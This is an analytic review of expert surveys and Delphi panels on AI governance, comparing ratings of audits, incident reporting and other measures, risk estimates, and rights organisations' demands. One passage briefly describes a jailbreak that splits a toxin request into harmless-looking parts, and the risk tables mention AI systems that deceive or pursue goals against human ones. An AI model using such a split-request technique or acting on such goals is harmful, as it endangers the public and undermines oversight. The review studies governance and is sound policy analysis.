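| Whistleblower protection | 75% | 72% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 86% | 82% | 78% | 70% | 53% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 79% | 74% | 63% | 59% | 49% |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | 78% | 72% | 54% | 51% | 45% |
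| Outside assessment of a company's own testing | 83% | 79% | 74% | 63% | 45% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 84% | 68% | 66% | 51% | 42% |

All eight measures score highest for weapons, though incident reporting scores equally high for critical sectors. All score lowest for democracy except incident reporting, which scores slightly lower for bias. Average agreement across the full list of 27 measures follows the same pattern, at 70% for weapons, 65% for critical sectors, 57% for bias and 52% for democracy.

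One likely reason is that AI companies can do more about sudden, recognisable misuse than about harm that builds up slowly. A filter can block a request for a dangerous virus's genome, but a thousand political messages might each be harmless and still distort an election together. The written comments give this some support. Experts considered emergency drills useful for acute risks but less so for bias or effects on democracy, because gradual harms are hard to rehearse.

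All eight measures had majority support for every harm, but some of the majorities were very small. Only 39 of the 76 respondents agreed that intolerable-risk thresholds would help protect democracy, and filtering got the same number.

Outside the top eight, the differences between harms are much larger:

| Measure | Weapons | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting risky capabilities, such as acting autonomously or browsing the web | 75% | 33% |
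| Customer screening | 70% | 39% |
| Advanced information security | 66% | 36% |
| Emergency drills | 63% | 34% |

At least 32 people must have agreed that capability restrictions would reduce the risk from weapons but not that they would reduce bias. This makes sense because most of these measures keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, while a biased hiring system causes harm when customers use it as intended.

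The percentages are out of all 76 respondents, so an "I don't know" lowers a measure's score as much as a disagreement does. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts thought the measure useless. On information security and bias, about a quarter of respondents disagreed and another quarter did not know.

Hardly any measures were rated higher for bias than for weapons. Giving vetted researchers basic access to a model scored 76% for bias and 72% for weapons, a difference of three people. Harmlessness training, which uses human feedback and similar methods to teach a model to avoid unsafe behaviour, scored 51% and 46%, a difference of four. The survey could not have found a measure that works for bias alone, because its list included none designed specifically for discrimination, such as a right to appeal against an automated decision. The ratings therefore don't show that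 whatever reduces bias also reduces the danger from weapons.

AI safety specialists also influenced the list before anyone from the other fields saw it. In June 2024, the researchers held a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in California. Before the workshop, 15 attendees rated an earlier list of 37 measures, and the researchers used the ratings to refine the list.

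The highest-rated measure for bias, at 80%, was advanced model access for vetted outside researchers, which can mean inspecting a model's internals or its training data. It scored 82% for weapons. This is good evidence of overlap, because the same access would let one researcher test for discrimination and another test for knowledge of pathogens. Experts who agree that the access is useful may still disagree about who should get it.

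The leading measure also depends on whether one counts all agreement or only "strongly agree" answers. On the stricter count, incident reporting leads for weapons and critical sectors with 58% each, and whistleblower protection leads for democracy with 39%. Data curation, which means filtering harmful or poor-quality material out of the training data, leads for bias with 47%, although its overall agreement of 66% is well below that of the leading measures.

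### What each field put in its ten

The ratings by harm combine the answers of all 76 people, so most of the ratings for bias come from people who work on something else. The experts' choice of ten measures is more useful for comparing the fields. Uuk and colleagues charted each field's picks as percentages of the whole panel, which can be converted into numbers of people and then into the share of each field that picked a measure.

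| Measure | AI safety (29) | Critical infrastructure (8) | Democracy (13) | Weapons (12) | Bias (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 76% | 75% | 46% | 58% | 57% |
| Incident reporting | 69% | 63% | 23% | 42% | 64% |
| Whistleblower protection | 52% | 38% | 69% | 50% | 57% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 52% | 50% | 77% | 42% | 43% |
| Governance structures | 52% | 50% | 54% | 50% | 36% |
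| Prohibiting high-stakes uses | 52% | 25% | 46% | 25% | 64% |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | 55% | 38% | 8% | 58% | 50% |
| Outside assessment of testing | 41% | 25% | 62% | 33% | 57% |
| Filtering | 38% | 50% | 31% | 58% | 43% |
| Information security | 52% | 88% | 15% | 42% | 14% |
| Releasing models in stages | 59% | 38% | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Advanced researcher access | 34% | 25% | 54% | 17% | 64% |
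| Risk assessment before training | 7% | 63% | 38% | 58% | 50% |

These percentages are imprecise because the groups are small. One person's answer changes the result by 12.5 percentage points among the critical-infrastructure experts, by 7 or 8 points in each of the democracy, weapons and bias groups, and by about 3 points among the AI safety experts. The 88% for information security represents seven out of eight people.

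Third-party audits and pre-deployment risk assessments have the broadest support, with at least two in five experts in every field choosing each. More experts chose incident reporting than risk assessments, but support was less even across fields, and only 3 of the 13 democracy experts chose it. One possible reason is that an incident report needs an identifiable incident, which the gradual spread of misleading content may not produce. This explanation is speculative, and the gap would look much less striking if two or three experts had answered differently.

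Of the 37 panel members who work on AI safety or critical infrastructure, 22 picked information security, compared with 4 of the 27 who work on democracy or bias. A funder who wants frontier AI companies to protect their models from theft may therefore get little help from groups working on discrimination.

The most surprising result is for risk assessment before training, which means forecasting what a model will be able to do and using the forecast in decisions about building it. Only 2 of the 29 AI safety experts picked it, compared with 24 of the other 47 experts. If the two groups had the same views, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 10,000 surveys, so it remains statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons one could make. Some respondents wrote that the methods for forecasting a model's capabilities are not mature enough, and AI safety experts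 may be more aware of this problem. The gap shows that experts in other fields sometimes want a measure more than extreme-risk specialists do, even when it concerns the specialists' own subject.

Half of the bias experts picked intolerable-risk thresholds, although thresholds had the lowest bias score of the eight priority measures, at 54%. The question about the ten measures concerned systemic risk in general, so these experts may have been thinking about weapons or power grids. If so, the overlap shows that people in one field also care about another field's problem, but not that their own organisations would gain from the measure or lobby for it.

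The thresholds in this survey also had only one consequence, an immediate halt to development and deployment. In their later survey on thresholds, Schuett and colleagues found general agreement that there should be several types, some of which would lead only to closer scrutiny or further safeguards. Only one democracy expert picked thresholds in 2024, but we can infer little from this about how that field would view a milder version.

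AI safety experts make up 38% of the panel, so they influence the totals most. If each field counted equally, the same five measures would still lead. Audits would have 62%, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and pre-deployment risk assessment would each have 52% or 53%, and governance structures would have 48%. The order below them would change, with risk assessment before training rising from 34% to 43%, slightly above thresholds at 42%.

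The lowest ranks among the eight priority measures deserve little weight. Someone who picked ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given measure 37% of the time. With 76 people, the standard error around that figure is about 5.5 points. Audits, at 64%, are far above it, but thresholds and outside assessment of testing, both at 45%, and filtering, at 42%, could be on the list by chance.

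Filtering made the list with 32 picks, one more than devoting a significant share of a company's staff and computing power to safety. Agreement scores for the safety measure ranged from 62% to 79%, while filtering's lowest score was 51%. Prohibiting high-stakes uses had 35 picks, more than three of the eight priority measures received, but fewer than half of the panel thought it would work for bias or democracy.

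### Why a measure can rate well and still be left out

Vetted researcher access had agreement scores between 68% and 76%. Its lowest score was higher than that of audits, but only 36% of respondents included it among their ten measures, compared with 64% for audits. Advanced researcher access scored even higher for three of the four harms, and 39% picked it.

The simplest explanation is that these measures partly do the same job. Suppose an auditor finds six of a model's ten serious flaws and independent researchers find five. If the auditor also finds all five, researcher access is valuable on its own but adds nothing to an audit. If the researchers instead find the four flaws the auditor misses, plus one the auditor finds, the two measures together catch all ten. Respondents don't have to consider this overlap when they rate each measure separately, but they do when they can choose only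 ten.

Uuk and colleagues also suggest that some measures may contribute less when others are present. By contrast, they think experts may find prohibiting high-stakes uses more effective when it is paired with other measures. This measure ranked sixth among the picks despite agreement scores of only 41% to 61%. Its description already required companies to identify their customers, so it depended on another measure.

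But the two questions also differ in scope. Respondents rated measures for one harm at a time but chose their ten for all systemic risks together, so they could reasonably prefer a measure that is vital for the harm they considered worst to one that helps a little with all four. Information security scored only 36% for bias and 49% for democracy, but 41% of respondents still picked it, most of them in the two fields where theft and sabotage are central concerns.

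Some of the differences may be noise. Each person had to give 108 ratings before choosing their ten measures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have answered such a complex survey inconsistently. Each measure also counted as one pick regardless of its cost. "Governance structures", which has five parts, took one of the ten places, as did a company's spending on safety, whatever the amount.

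### The reasons experts gave

The respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments. Uuk and colleagues read them and used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to help find patterns and shorten summaries, which they then checked. They use words like "many" and "several" instead of counts to describe how common a view was, so readers can see which arguments experts made but not how many experts accepted each one.

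Supporters of incident reporting often compared it to aviation, where reports of near misses allow other airlines to fix a fault before it kills anyone. They considered reporting especially useful against weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Several wanted prompt reports that included near misses, and some said that companies would need clear procedures and a reason to report. The aviation comparison only partly holds, because a near-collision is much easier to recognise than a model that nearly helped someone make a pathogen. One expert also warned that the recipients could receive more reports than they could handle.

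Third-party audits were the most popular measure. Experts liked them because an outsider has less reason to overlook a problem, and many wanted audits to include red teaming. Their doubts were mostly about whether anyone can yet do audits well, because there were no standard evaluation methods and auditors would need both expertise and independence from the company. Some respondents thought audits would miss complex or long-term risks. Although 79% expected audits to reduce bias, others thought auditors might struggle to detect bias or dangers that develop slowly.

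Many respondents considered pre-deployment risk assessments basic good practice, provided that experts on the relevant harm take part. Several objected that the result depends heavily on who does the assessment. A company that has spent a great deal on a model has an interest in concluding that it is safe to release. Others pointed out that nobody can assess a risk they haven't thought of. Some considered the assessments more feasible for certain harms, including weapons, than for others.

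The comments explain why audits and risk assessments belong in the same set of ten. The main objection to a company assessing its own risks is its conflict of interest, which an outside audit reduces. An audit helps less with dangers that neither the company nor the auditor has imagined, but incident reporting can reveal them.

The researchers also concluded that experts considered internal company measures less effective without independent oversight. The comments may well support this, but the numbers do so only weakly. Governance structures came fifth among the picks, ahead of outside assessment of testing, and a large safety budget had higher agreement scores than intolerable-risk thresholds for three of the four harms.

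### How far the ratings can be trusted

The most serious limit is the assumption of ideal enforcement, which let respondents ignore problems they raised in their own comments, such as the lack of audit standards and the shortage of independent auditors. The researchers admit that this probably made some measures look more effective than they would be in practice, and several participants complained that their answers rested on big "ifs". The assumption also affects the ranking, because audits of frontier models are hard to do well and so gain more from it than bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws and are fairly easy to run. The ratings are best read as estimates of the most each measure could achieve. Panels that asked about feasibility in real politics are needed to assess how much of that is achievable.

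For each measure, at least 91% of respondents did not say that it was technically infeasible, and for each of the eight priorities the figure was at least 97%. These figures include people who answered "I don't know". Only 24 of the 76 respondents wrote anything about feasibility, and many of their comments were sceptical.

Respondents also did not estimate the size of any effect. Someone could agree that a measure would "effectively reduce" a harm whether they expected it to cut the risk by a tenth or by nine tenths. They did not weigh drawbacks either, so a measure could score well even if it made models much less useful or kept small companies out of the market. Uuk and colleagues warn that the percentages are not endorsements of adoption, but they still recommend that regulators make audits and incident reporting mandatory. That opinion is reasonable, but it needs an argument about drawbacks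 that cannot come from the survey.

Only 25% of those invited responded, and they may differ from the 227 who didn't. The gap was widest for industry, which made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who replied. Six of roughly 52 industry staff responded, or about 12%, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of the people from nonprofits. The researchers suggest that the missing industry staff might have known more about practical obstacles, and that academics and people from nonprofits may worry more about AI. They also ran the survey in August, during the holidays, which probably lowered the response rate.

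The lead author and two of his five co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. They published enough detail for others to recalculate most of the results, and their affiliation is no reason to suspect miscounting. It could have had more influence on the choice of measures, the invitations and the decision to stop at eight. It may also have affected who replied, since people who consider extreme risk a distraction from present harms have less reason to answer a long questionnaire from such an organisation. The bias experts in the sample may therefore be more supportive of extreme-risk measures than their field as a whole.

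Audits, risk assessments and incident reporting also ranked highly in a 2023 survey, in which half the respondents worked for AI companies. The later panel included almost nobody from industry, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on company staff. However, the two surveys are not independent, because they share an author, Noemi Dreksler, and Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the earlier list.

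As in 2023, respondents could suggest missing measures. Several wanted fines for companies that break the rules and liability for the damage their models cause. Both are ways of making companies comply, which the instructions had told respondents to assume they would do. Others proposed public impact assessments, consultation with citizens before a model's release, and a tax on technology companies to pay for outside safety work.

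## Delphi panels on law, feasibility and remaining risk

Uuk and colleagues had their respondents assume ideal enforcement, but three Delphi panels did not make that assumption. RAND asked American experts which kinds of law and policy might lead people to behave more safely. A Finnish-led team asked European experts what they wanted from AI policy and what they expected to happen. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked how likely catastrophes would be if governments and companies made a reasonable effort to prevent them.

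### Which laws American experts found promising

Romanosky and colleagues ran the RAND panel online, over three rounds, in January and February 2025. The 24 experts judged whether 11 categories of law and policy would give people a reason to act in ways that make an AI catastrophe less likely. The panel considered extreme risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, rather than AI policy in general.

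The experts found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. These judgments are relative, because the panel was not very optimistic about the list as a whole.

To see how an incentive to disclose works, suppose a university researcher finds that a chatbot will explain how to make a toxin if she splits the request into harmless-looking parts. The company's terms of use may forbid such probing, so she could lose her account or be sued if she reports the flaw. A legal safe harbour protects researchers who test in good faith, and a bug bounty pays them for finding flaws. A disclosure programme gives her someone to contact and gives the company time to fix the flaw before she publishes. Romanosky and colleagues think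 that well-designed disclosure programmes and safe harbours could fix some of the category's shortcomings in the near term. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of their report, industry commitments and state-level action could put these in place without the federal government.

These measures achieve part of what an audit does and are politically easier to adopt. They can reveal flaws in products that outsiders already use, but they don't bring anyone into the company to examine a model before release, and the company may be free to ignore the reported flaws. Voluntary standards have a related weakness, since the companies most likely to follow them would have been careful anyway. The main argument for making audits mandatory is that they would also cover careless companies.

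The panel thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on the more promising categories that don't need federal involvement. They expect progress to depend on states, companies and nongovernmental organisations.

Cibralic and colleagues, also at RAND, later worked out what business and civil society could do. They drew on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario. They describe three roles: managing technical and operational risks, changing incentives through markets and networks, and supporting social stability and public trust. Many companies and charities could start now, since the researchers looked for actions that are feasible under existing law and market conditions. But the researchers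 claim only that such actions sometimes make up for gaps in government action.

The American panel's forecast deserves some caution because people who know AI policy well aren't necessarily good at predicting what Congress will do over a decade. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI the same day, so federal regulation looked especially remote when the panel met. The panellists' growing scepticism about feasibility over the three rounds may have come from the news as much as from one another's arguments.

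A forecast like this can also be self-fulfilling. If funders stop paying for work on mandatory audits because experts think no such law can pass, fewer people will have a workable bill ready when a serious incident changes legislators' minds.

### Low desirability or low feasibility

A measure can rank near the bottom of the RAND list because experts think it is a bad idea, because they think it will never pass, or both. The two published summaries give different impressions of the reason. According to RAND's own summary, the experts considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. According to ThinkTankWeekly's, they considered nearly all the categories desirable and doubted only their feasibility in current American politics.

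The summaries also give different panel sizes, 24 in RAND's and 16 in ThinkTankWeekly's. Sixteen might be the number who finished, but that is a guess. RAND's account deserves more weight because the study is its own. That account doesn't support the conclusion that experts want mandatory audits and that politics is the only obstacle.

Suppose experts rate two laws from 1 to 5. They give the first 4.5 for desirability and 1.5 for feasibility, and the second 3 for both. Both laws average 3, so they would tie in a combined ranking, but they need different kinds of help. A funder who wanted to help the first would pay for lobbying and public campaigns. The second needs a better design before anyone campaigns for it, because experts are lukewarm about it.

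ThinkTankWeekly also gives average effectiveness ratings according to whose behaviour the law is meant to change: 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. These figures are second-hand and come without a scale, but the order is plausible. Regulators can find a company and fine it, but a fine will not deter a terrorist who is willing to commit mass murder. If the order is right, laws aimed at developers would work against malicious users mainly by making companies build models that are harder to misuse.

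### Why audits rank high in some surveys and low in this one

Third-party audits came third in the 2023 survey, and in the 2024 survey between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that such audits would reduce each of the four harms. The low rank of mandatory audits in the RAND study has several possible explanations, some of which can be tested better than others with the data.

The 2023 survey from GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) covered measures that companies might adopt voluntarily. An expert who supported audits in that survey could still oppose a law requiring them, for example out of fear that it would lock in a bad method before anyone knows how to audit a frontier model well.

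The RAND results contain a fairly good test of this explanation. The same 24 people placed voluntary safety standards near the top and mandatory ones near the bottom. The choice of experts, the date and the political situation were the same for both, so they can't by themselves explain the gap. Compulsion must have counted against the standards, either because the experts disliked it or because they thought it couldn't pass. The test isn't perfect, because the experts may also have pictured stricter standards when they read "mandatory". Compulsion very likely counted against audits too.

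But this can't be the whole explanation, because the audits in the 2024 survey were also required by law, and experts rated them very highly. So experts can think highly of compulsory audits under ideal conditions. The rating in the RAND study is probably lower because of some mixture of politics, doubts about enforcement and worries about cost.

Scoring mandatory audits separately for desirability and feasibility would show how much of the experts' objection is political. To isolate the effect of enforcement, a researcher could ask the same experts to rate audits both in the United States as it is and in a country with a competent regulator. If they rated audits as much more desirable in the country with a competent regulator, their objection would be to poor enforcement rather than to audits themselves, and a funder could respond by paying to train auditors and develop audit methods.

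The panels also had different members, but the three groups weren't all asked the same question about audits, so the results can't show how much of the clash comes from who answered. Panels can differ a lot. Ojanen and colleagues mention an earlier Delphi on AI ethics by Stahl and colleagues (2023) in which formal regulation was among the least popular ways of governing AI. Their own European respondents viewed it much more favourably.

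The RAND result is a reason for caution about seeking audits through a federal mandate, but none of this makes the high ratings for audits wrong. The panel's forecast was about federal action, so a state or EU audit requirement wouldn't contradict it.

### What European experts wanted and what they expected

In the European study, which Ojanen and colleagues published in December 2025, the same people rated both desirability and probability, so differences between panels can't explain a gap between the two ratings. The panelists answered in mid-2024, before the American panel met.

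The largest gaps were for strong global institutions and citizen participation, which most of the panel wanted but far fewer expected. Another item, closer to the concerns of extreme-risk specialists, covered severe restrictions within the next few years on developing and deploying ever larger and more capable models because of safety concerns. Ten of the 21 people who answered considered this desirable and five undesirable, while 46% thought it unlikely to happen and 41% were neutral about its likelihood.

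The experts already agree on global institutions, so campaigners for these need to convince governments, but half the experts would first have to be won over to restrictions on large models. Several respondents worried more about near- and medium-term harm than about existential risk, and one considered the safety perspective insufficient on its own because they saw the concentration of power as the main danger.

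Most of the experts (81%) expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, but only 19% thought EU regulation was likely to hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere. Only two of the 22 people in that round came from industry, and a panel with more company staff might have been more pessimistic about the effects of regulation.

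Experts can also rate a measure as improbable when it is feasible. Citizen panels, for example, are fairly cheap to set up, and many governments have done it, but an expert might rate them as improbable because nobody in Brussels wants them badly enough. The European figures are forecasts of what will happen rather than estimates of what determined campaigners could achieve.

When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the EU's AI Act flexible as technology changes, respondents put enforcement first. Twelve of 18 gave the highest possible rating to sufficient resources for national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Only a third gave it to a technology-neutral definition of AI, and 11% to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The European experts were thus most concerned with having a regulator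 able to do its job, which respondents to the 2024 survey had to assume. They did not strongly agree on whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcer, though they wanted it to.

The European panel differed most strikingly from RAND's American panel on self-regulation. The American panel put voluntary standards among its two best options, but four in five of the Europeans disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, and 10% agreed. One respondent argued that voluntary arrangements had already failed in Britain, where companies promised early access to their models for testing and then did not provide it.

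The two panels may disagree less than it seems. Someone can think that a voluntary standard is the best measure available in the United States and that the EU would be foolish to rely on one. 55% of the European respondents rated work on standards with industry as important for keeping the AI Act flexible. EU standards fill in the details of an existing law, while an American standard may have to work without one. The wording of the European statement may also have mattered, since "continue to rely on industry self-regulation" makes standards sound like a substitute for law.

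The European panel was also divided on whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of frontier models. One respondent thought talk of safety was partly too narrow for AI but could get countries to cooperate. If so, extreme-risk specialists might find allies abroad for measures such as shared evaluations, even among people who care more about other harms.

### How much risk would be left

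The MIT study ranked risks, not measures, but it is relevant because Noetel and his colleagues asked the experts to imagine two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The respondents got no more detail about these efforts.

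The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point representing a 1% chance of that level over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The researchers averaged the experts' percentages.

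Two of the risks come closest to extreme risk. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or a system pursuing unintended goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. The table shows these two and three others for which the researchers gave both figures. The last column shows the fall as a share of the original risk.

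| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Approximate relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics (an unsafe race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

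On average, the experts expected that a reasonable effort would remove slightly less than half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. The other risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. In total, five risks stayed above 10%, compared with 18 under business as usual.

The exact count of five is not very meaningful. Noetel and his colleagues chose 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below it. Power centralisation, at 11%, is one of the five and AI pursuing its own goals, at 9%, is not, although there is no practical difference between the two figures.

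It is also wrong to add the percentages together because, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) pointed out, the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. For example, an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so two 12% risks might largely cover the same events.

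### How seriously to take the 12%

The 12% figure includes catastrophes without mass death, because a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to qualify as a catastrophe on this scale. The costliest hurricanes have caused about that much damage. One expert may have pictured malware that shuts down banks for a week and another a pandemic that kills millions, and both scenarios count equally. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have thought about the kinds that are easiest to quantify.

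Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, about 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The definitions differ too much for these estimates to refute the MIT panel, but they show how much an estimate can depend on the definition used.

The MIT estimates may also be too high, for several reasons. In long-range forecasting, specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate predictions do. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each one rated the risks in their own field, which people tend to take especially seriously. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

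The averages also hide sharp disagreement among the experts about the probability of catastrophe. If half of a panel gave a 2% chance and the other half 41%, the average would be 21.5%, the same as the figure for dangerous capabilities, even though no one's estimate was close to it. The published confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% is for the average, so it does not show that most experts' estimates fell within that range.

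Even if the estimates were ten times too high, a reasonable effort at prevention would still leave a risk of more than 1% over five years, which is high for a harm on this scale.

### Why this is indirect evidence about particular measures

Nobody told the respondents which measures "pragmatic mitigations" included, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% is not necessarily the effect of the measures that experts rank highest. One expert could have pictured dangerous-capability evaluations and incident reporting, another liability for damages, and another a treaty. Noetel and his colleagues kept the description short because they thought that a specific one, such as a percentage of national income, would have anchored people on a number that meant little to them. Six people who tested the survey took the phrase to mean realistic near-term action. The researchers accept that respondents may still have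 imagined different packages, so the 12% is an average of estimates that may assume different kinds of effort.

Competitive dynamics had the largest relative fall in the table, which suggests that some of these packages went well beyond the usual lists. Audits or evaluations alone seem unlikely to slow a race between companies or states that much. The experts who rated this risk may have had some form of coordination between governments in mind.

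Some consensus measures are also already part of business as usual. The leading companies were red teaming their models in 2023, so in late 2025 the experts were asked to assume that this would continue. The 21.5% therefore already reflects any benefit from it. The fall to 12% is the expected benefit of additional effort, so it can't be used to estimate how well existing measures work.

The average severity rating also fell by a similar amount for each of the 24 risks, including environmental harm and inequality, with drops of between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Most people will give a lower rating when asked to imagine the world making an effort, so the uniformity looks more like general confidence that effort helps than a judgement about any particular measure.

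Larger falls in the estimates for some risks don't show that those risks are easier to reduce. The researchers offer three explanations: experts may think mitigation works better against those risks, work on them may already be under way, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. The study can't distinguish between these. The relative falls in the table partly correct for high starting points, and on that measure the falls for the two risks closest to extreme risk look fairly typical.

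Noetel and his colleagues list as a limitation that their study did not ask about measures, and they suggest a separate Delphi on how effective and practical different measures are. Such a panel could ask, for instance, for the chance of catastrophe with and without third-party audits, all else being equal. Until someone runs it, any link between the rankings of measures and the estimates of remaining risk has to be inferred. Cheap, popular measures are the most likely to count as pragmatic. If most respondents had those in mind, they expected a substantial risk to remain even after governments and companies adopted them.

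This gives funders a reason to also consider expensive and unpopular measures, such as stopping development at an intolerable-risk threshold, which many respondents would probably not have called pragmatic. It is not evidence that those measures would work. Some of the remaining risk may persist under any policy. One respondent, for example, expected cyberattacks to be a permanent part of AI risk.

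The MIT AI Risk Initiative's panel gave the most responsibility for addressing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. A company that slows down to invest in safety pays for it alone, while everyone benefits. The Initiative therefore argues that voluntary action is insufficient and that AI needs enforceable rules, for example on liability, insurance or transparency. This is a good argument, but it rests on economics and the researchers' own reasoning, because the panel did not rate whether such rules would work.

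It is also in tension with the RAND results, because the kind of enforceable rule that the MIT team considers necessary is close to what the American experts found least promising. Both groups could be right, since a law can be necessary and still have little chance of passing. At least one person, Elie Alhajjar, co-wrote both the RAND report and the MIT paper, which has 188 authors, many of whom served on its panel.

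## What ethics and rights organisations ask for

The discrimination experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues answered as individuals, from a list of measures that other people had written. Ethics and rights organisations state their own demands in testimony, position papers and joint letters. These demands are harder to compare than survey answers because an organisation usually writes about a particular bill or hearing. An organisation that doesn't mention whistleblowers in its testimony on hiring software may still want to protect them.

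Even so, the documents of 2025 and 2026 have a lot in common. The organisations want outside scrutiny backed by law, mostly of systems that already affect people. Several also want limits on what companies may do or own, regardless of how well their models do in audits.

### Scrutiny with legal force

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, is among the AI industry's sharpest critics. In *Public Policymaking on AI*, Finn (2025) told Philadelphia's city council that the institute wants to steer the industry away from commercial surveillance and concentrated power. The institute has little faith in voluntary promises. In 2024 its co-directors, Kak and West, called a series of Senate forums on AI a stalling tactic and said that a list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. In autumn 2026 Finn similarly criticised an AI climate pledge that would let signatories choose their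 own steps.

The AI Now Institute's work includes safety. According to its *Press Archives*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, has pointed to the rigorous standards and methods that already exist in the field of risk assessment. Her position here is close to that of the extreme-risk specialists, though established methods would leave companies less room to invent their own. The institute has also published reports on how nuclear regulation is being weakened for the sake of AI and on the national-security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks.

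AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, takes a milder position. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make artificial general intelligence the only concern, because highly capable models already need urgent governance. It has also worried that the EU's AI Act gives outsiders too little access to AI systems for the law to work well.

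The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at a New York City Council hearing on several AI bills in October 2026. Former employees of AI companies had told the council that the companies did not test carefully enough for risks before deployment. EPIC considers these concerns more urgent as companies build systems with wider effects on privacy, security and safety. It also noted that no representative of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Meta could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe. This matters to a rights organisation because people with a right to compensation may receive little if nobody can pay.

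The organisations have put much of their joint effort into the more basic question of whether American states may regulate AI at all. In 2025 a coalition that included the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, opposed a provision against state AI laws in a Republican budget bill. Truthout's *Dangerous Giveaway to Big Tech CEOs Included in GOP's Draft Budget Bill* reported that the coalition defended states' ability to lead on "safety, fairness, and accountability".

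AI Now signed a later letter against the Great American AI Act, a 2026 proposal for national rules that would override state laws. The letter, which Check My Ads published, asked Congress to set a strong federal minimum that states could build on. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, Ben Winters said the bill would let companies act with impunity and often prevent states from protecting their residents.

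This dispute also matters for extreme risk, because some rules for frontier AI companies are state laws. A funder who wants to keep those laws has allies, including some who care little about extreme risk.

### How an audit finds discrimination

Rights organisations and extreme-risk specialists both call for audits, but the term has two histories. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces one of them to company accounts and factory safety. From 1844, Britain required company directors to give investors audited financial statements, and unions later pushed for safety audits of dangerous workplaces. In both cases, an auditor checks an organisation's claims, usually with its cooperation.

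The other history begins with field experiments on discrimination, which social scientists have run since the 1950s. The researcher changes one characteristic of otherwise similar people and sees whether they are treated differently. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under white-sounding or black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

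The same method works on software. Suppose an auditor gives a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and the tool shortlists 30% of the applicants with one kind of name and 20% of those with the other. The gap is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 pairs, the same rates would mean six applicants against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

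The auditor in this example can work without the company's help if they can submit applications and see the results. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a similar approach in 2018 to test systems that classify faces by gender, and found them much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a different exercise:

| | Discrimination audit | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
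|---|---|---|
| Question | Do similar people get different results? | Can the model do something that would enable mass harm? |
| Object | Usually a system in use, such as a hiring tool | The model, ideally before release |
| Evidence | Differences across many cases | A few successes at a dangerous task can be enough |
| Typical tester | Researchers, journalists, rights organisations | Company staff, specialist contractors, government institutes |
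| Typical response | Correct the system, compensate people or stop the use | Add safeguards, restrict access or delay release |

The difference in timing is the hardest to reconcile. An audit of a hiring tool after a year of use can still help later applicants and support claims by earlier ones, but an audit that finds a model can help design a pathogen does much less good once thousands of people have a copy.

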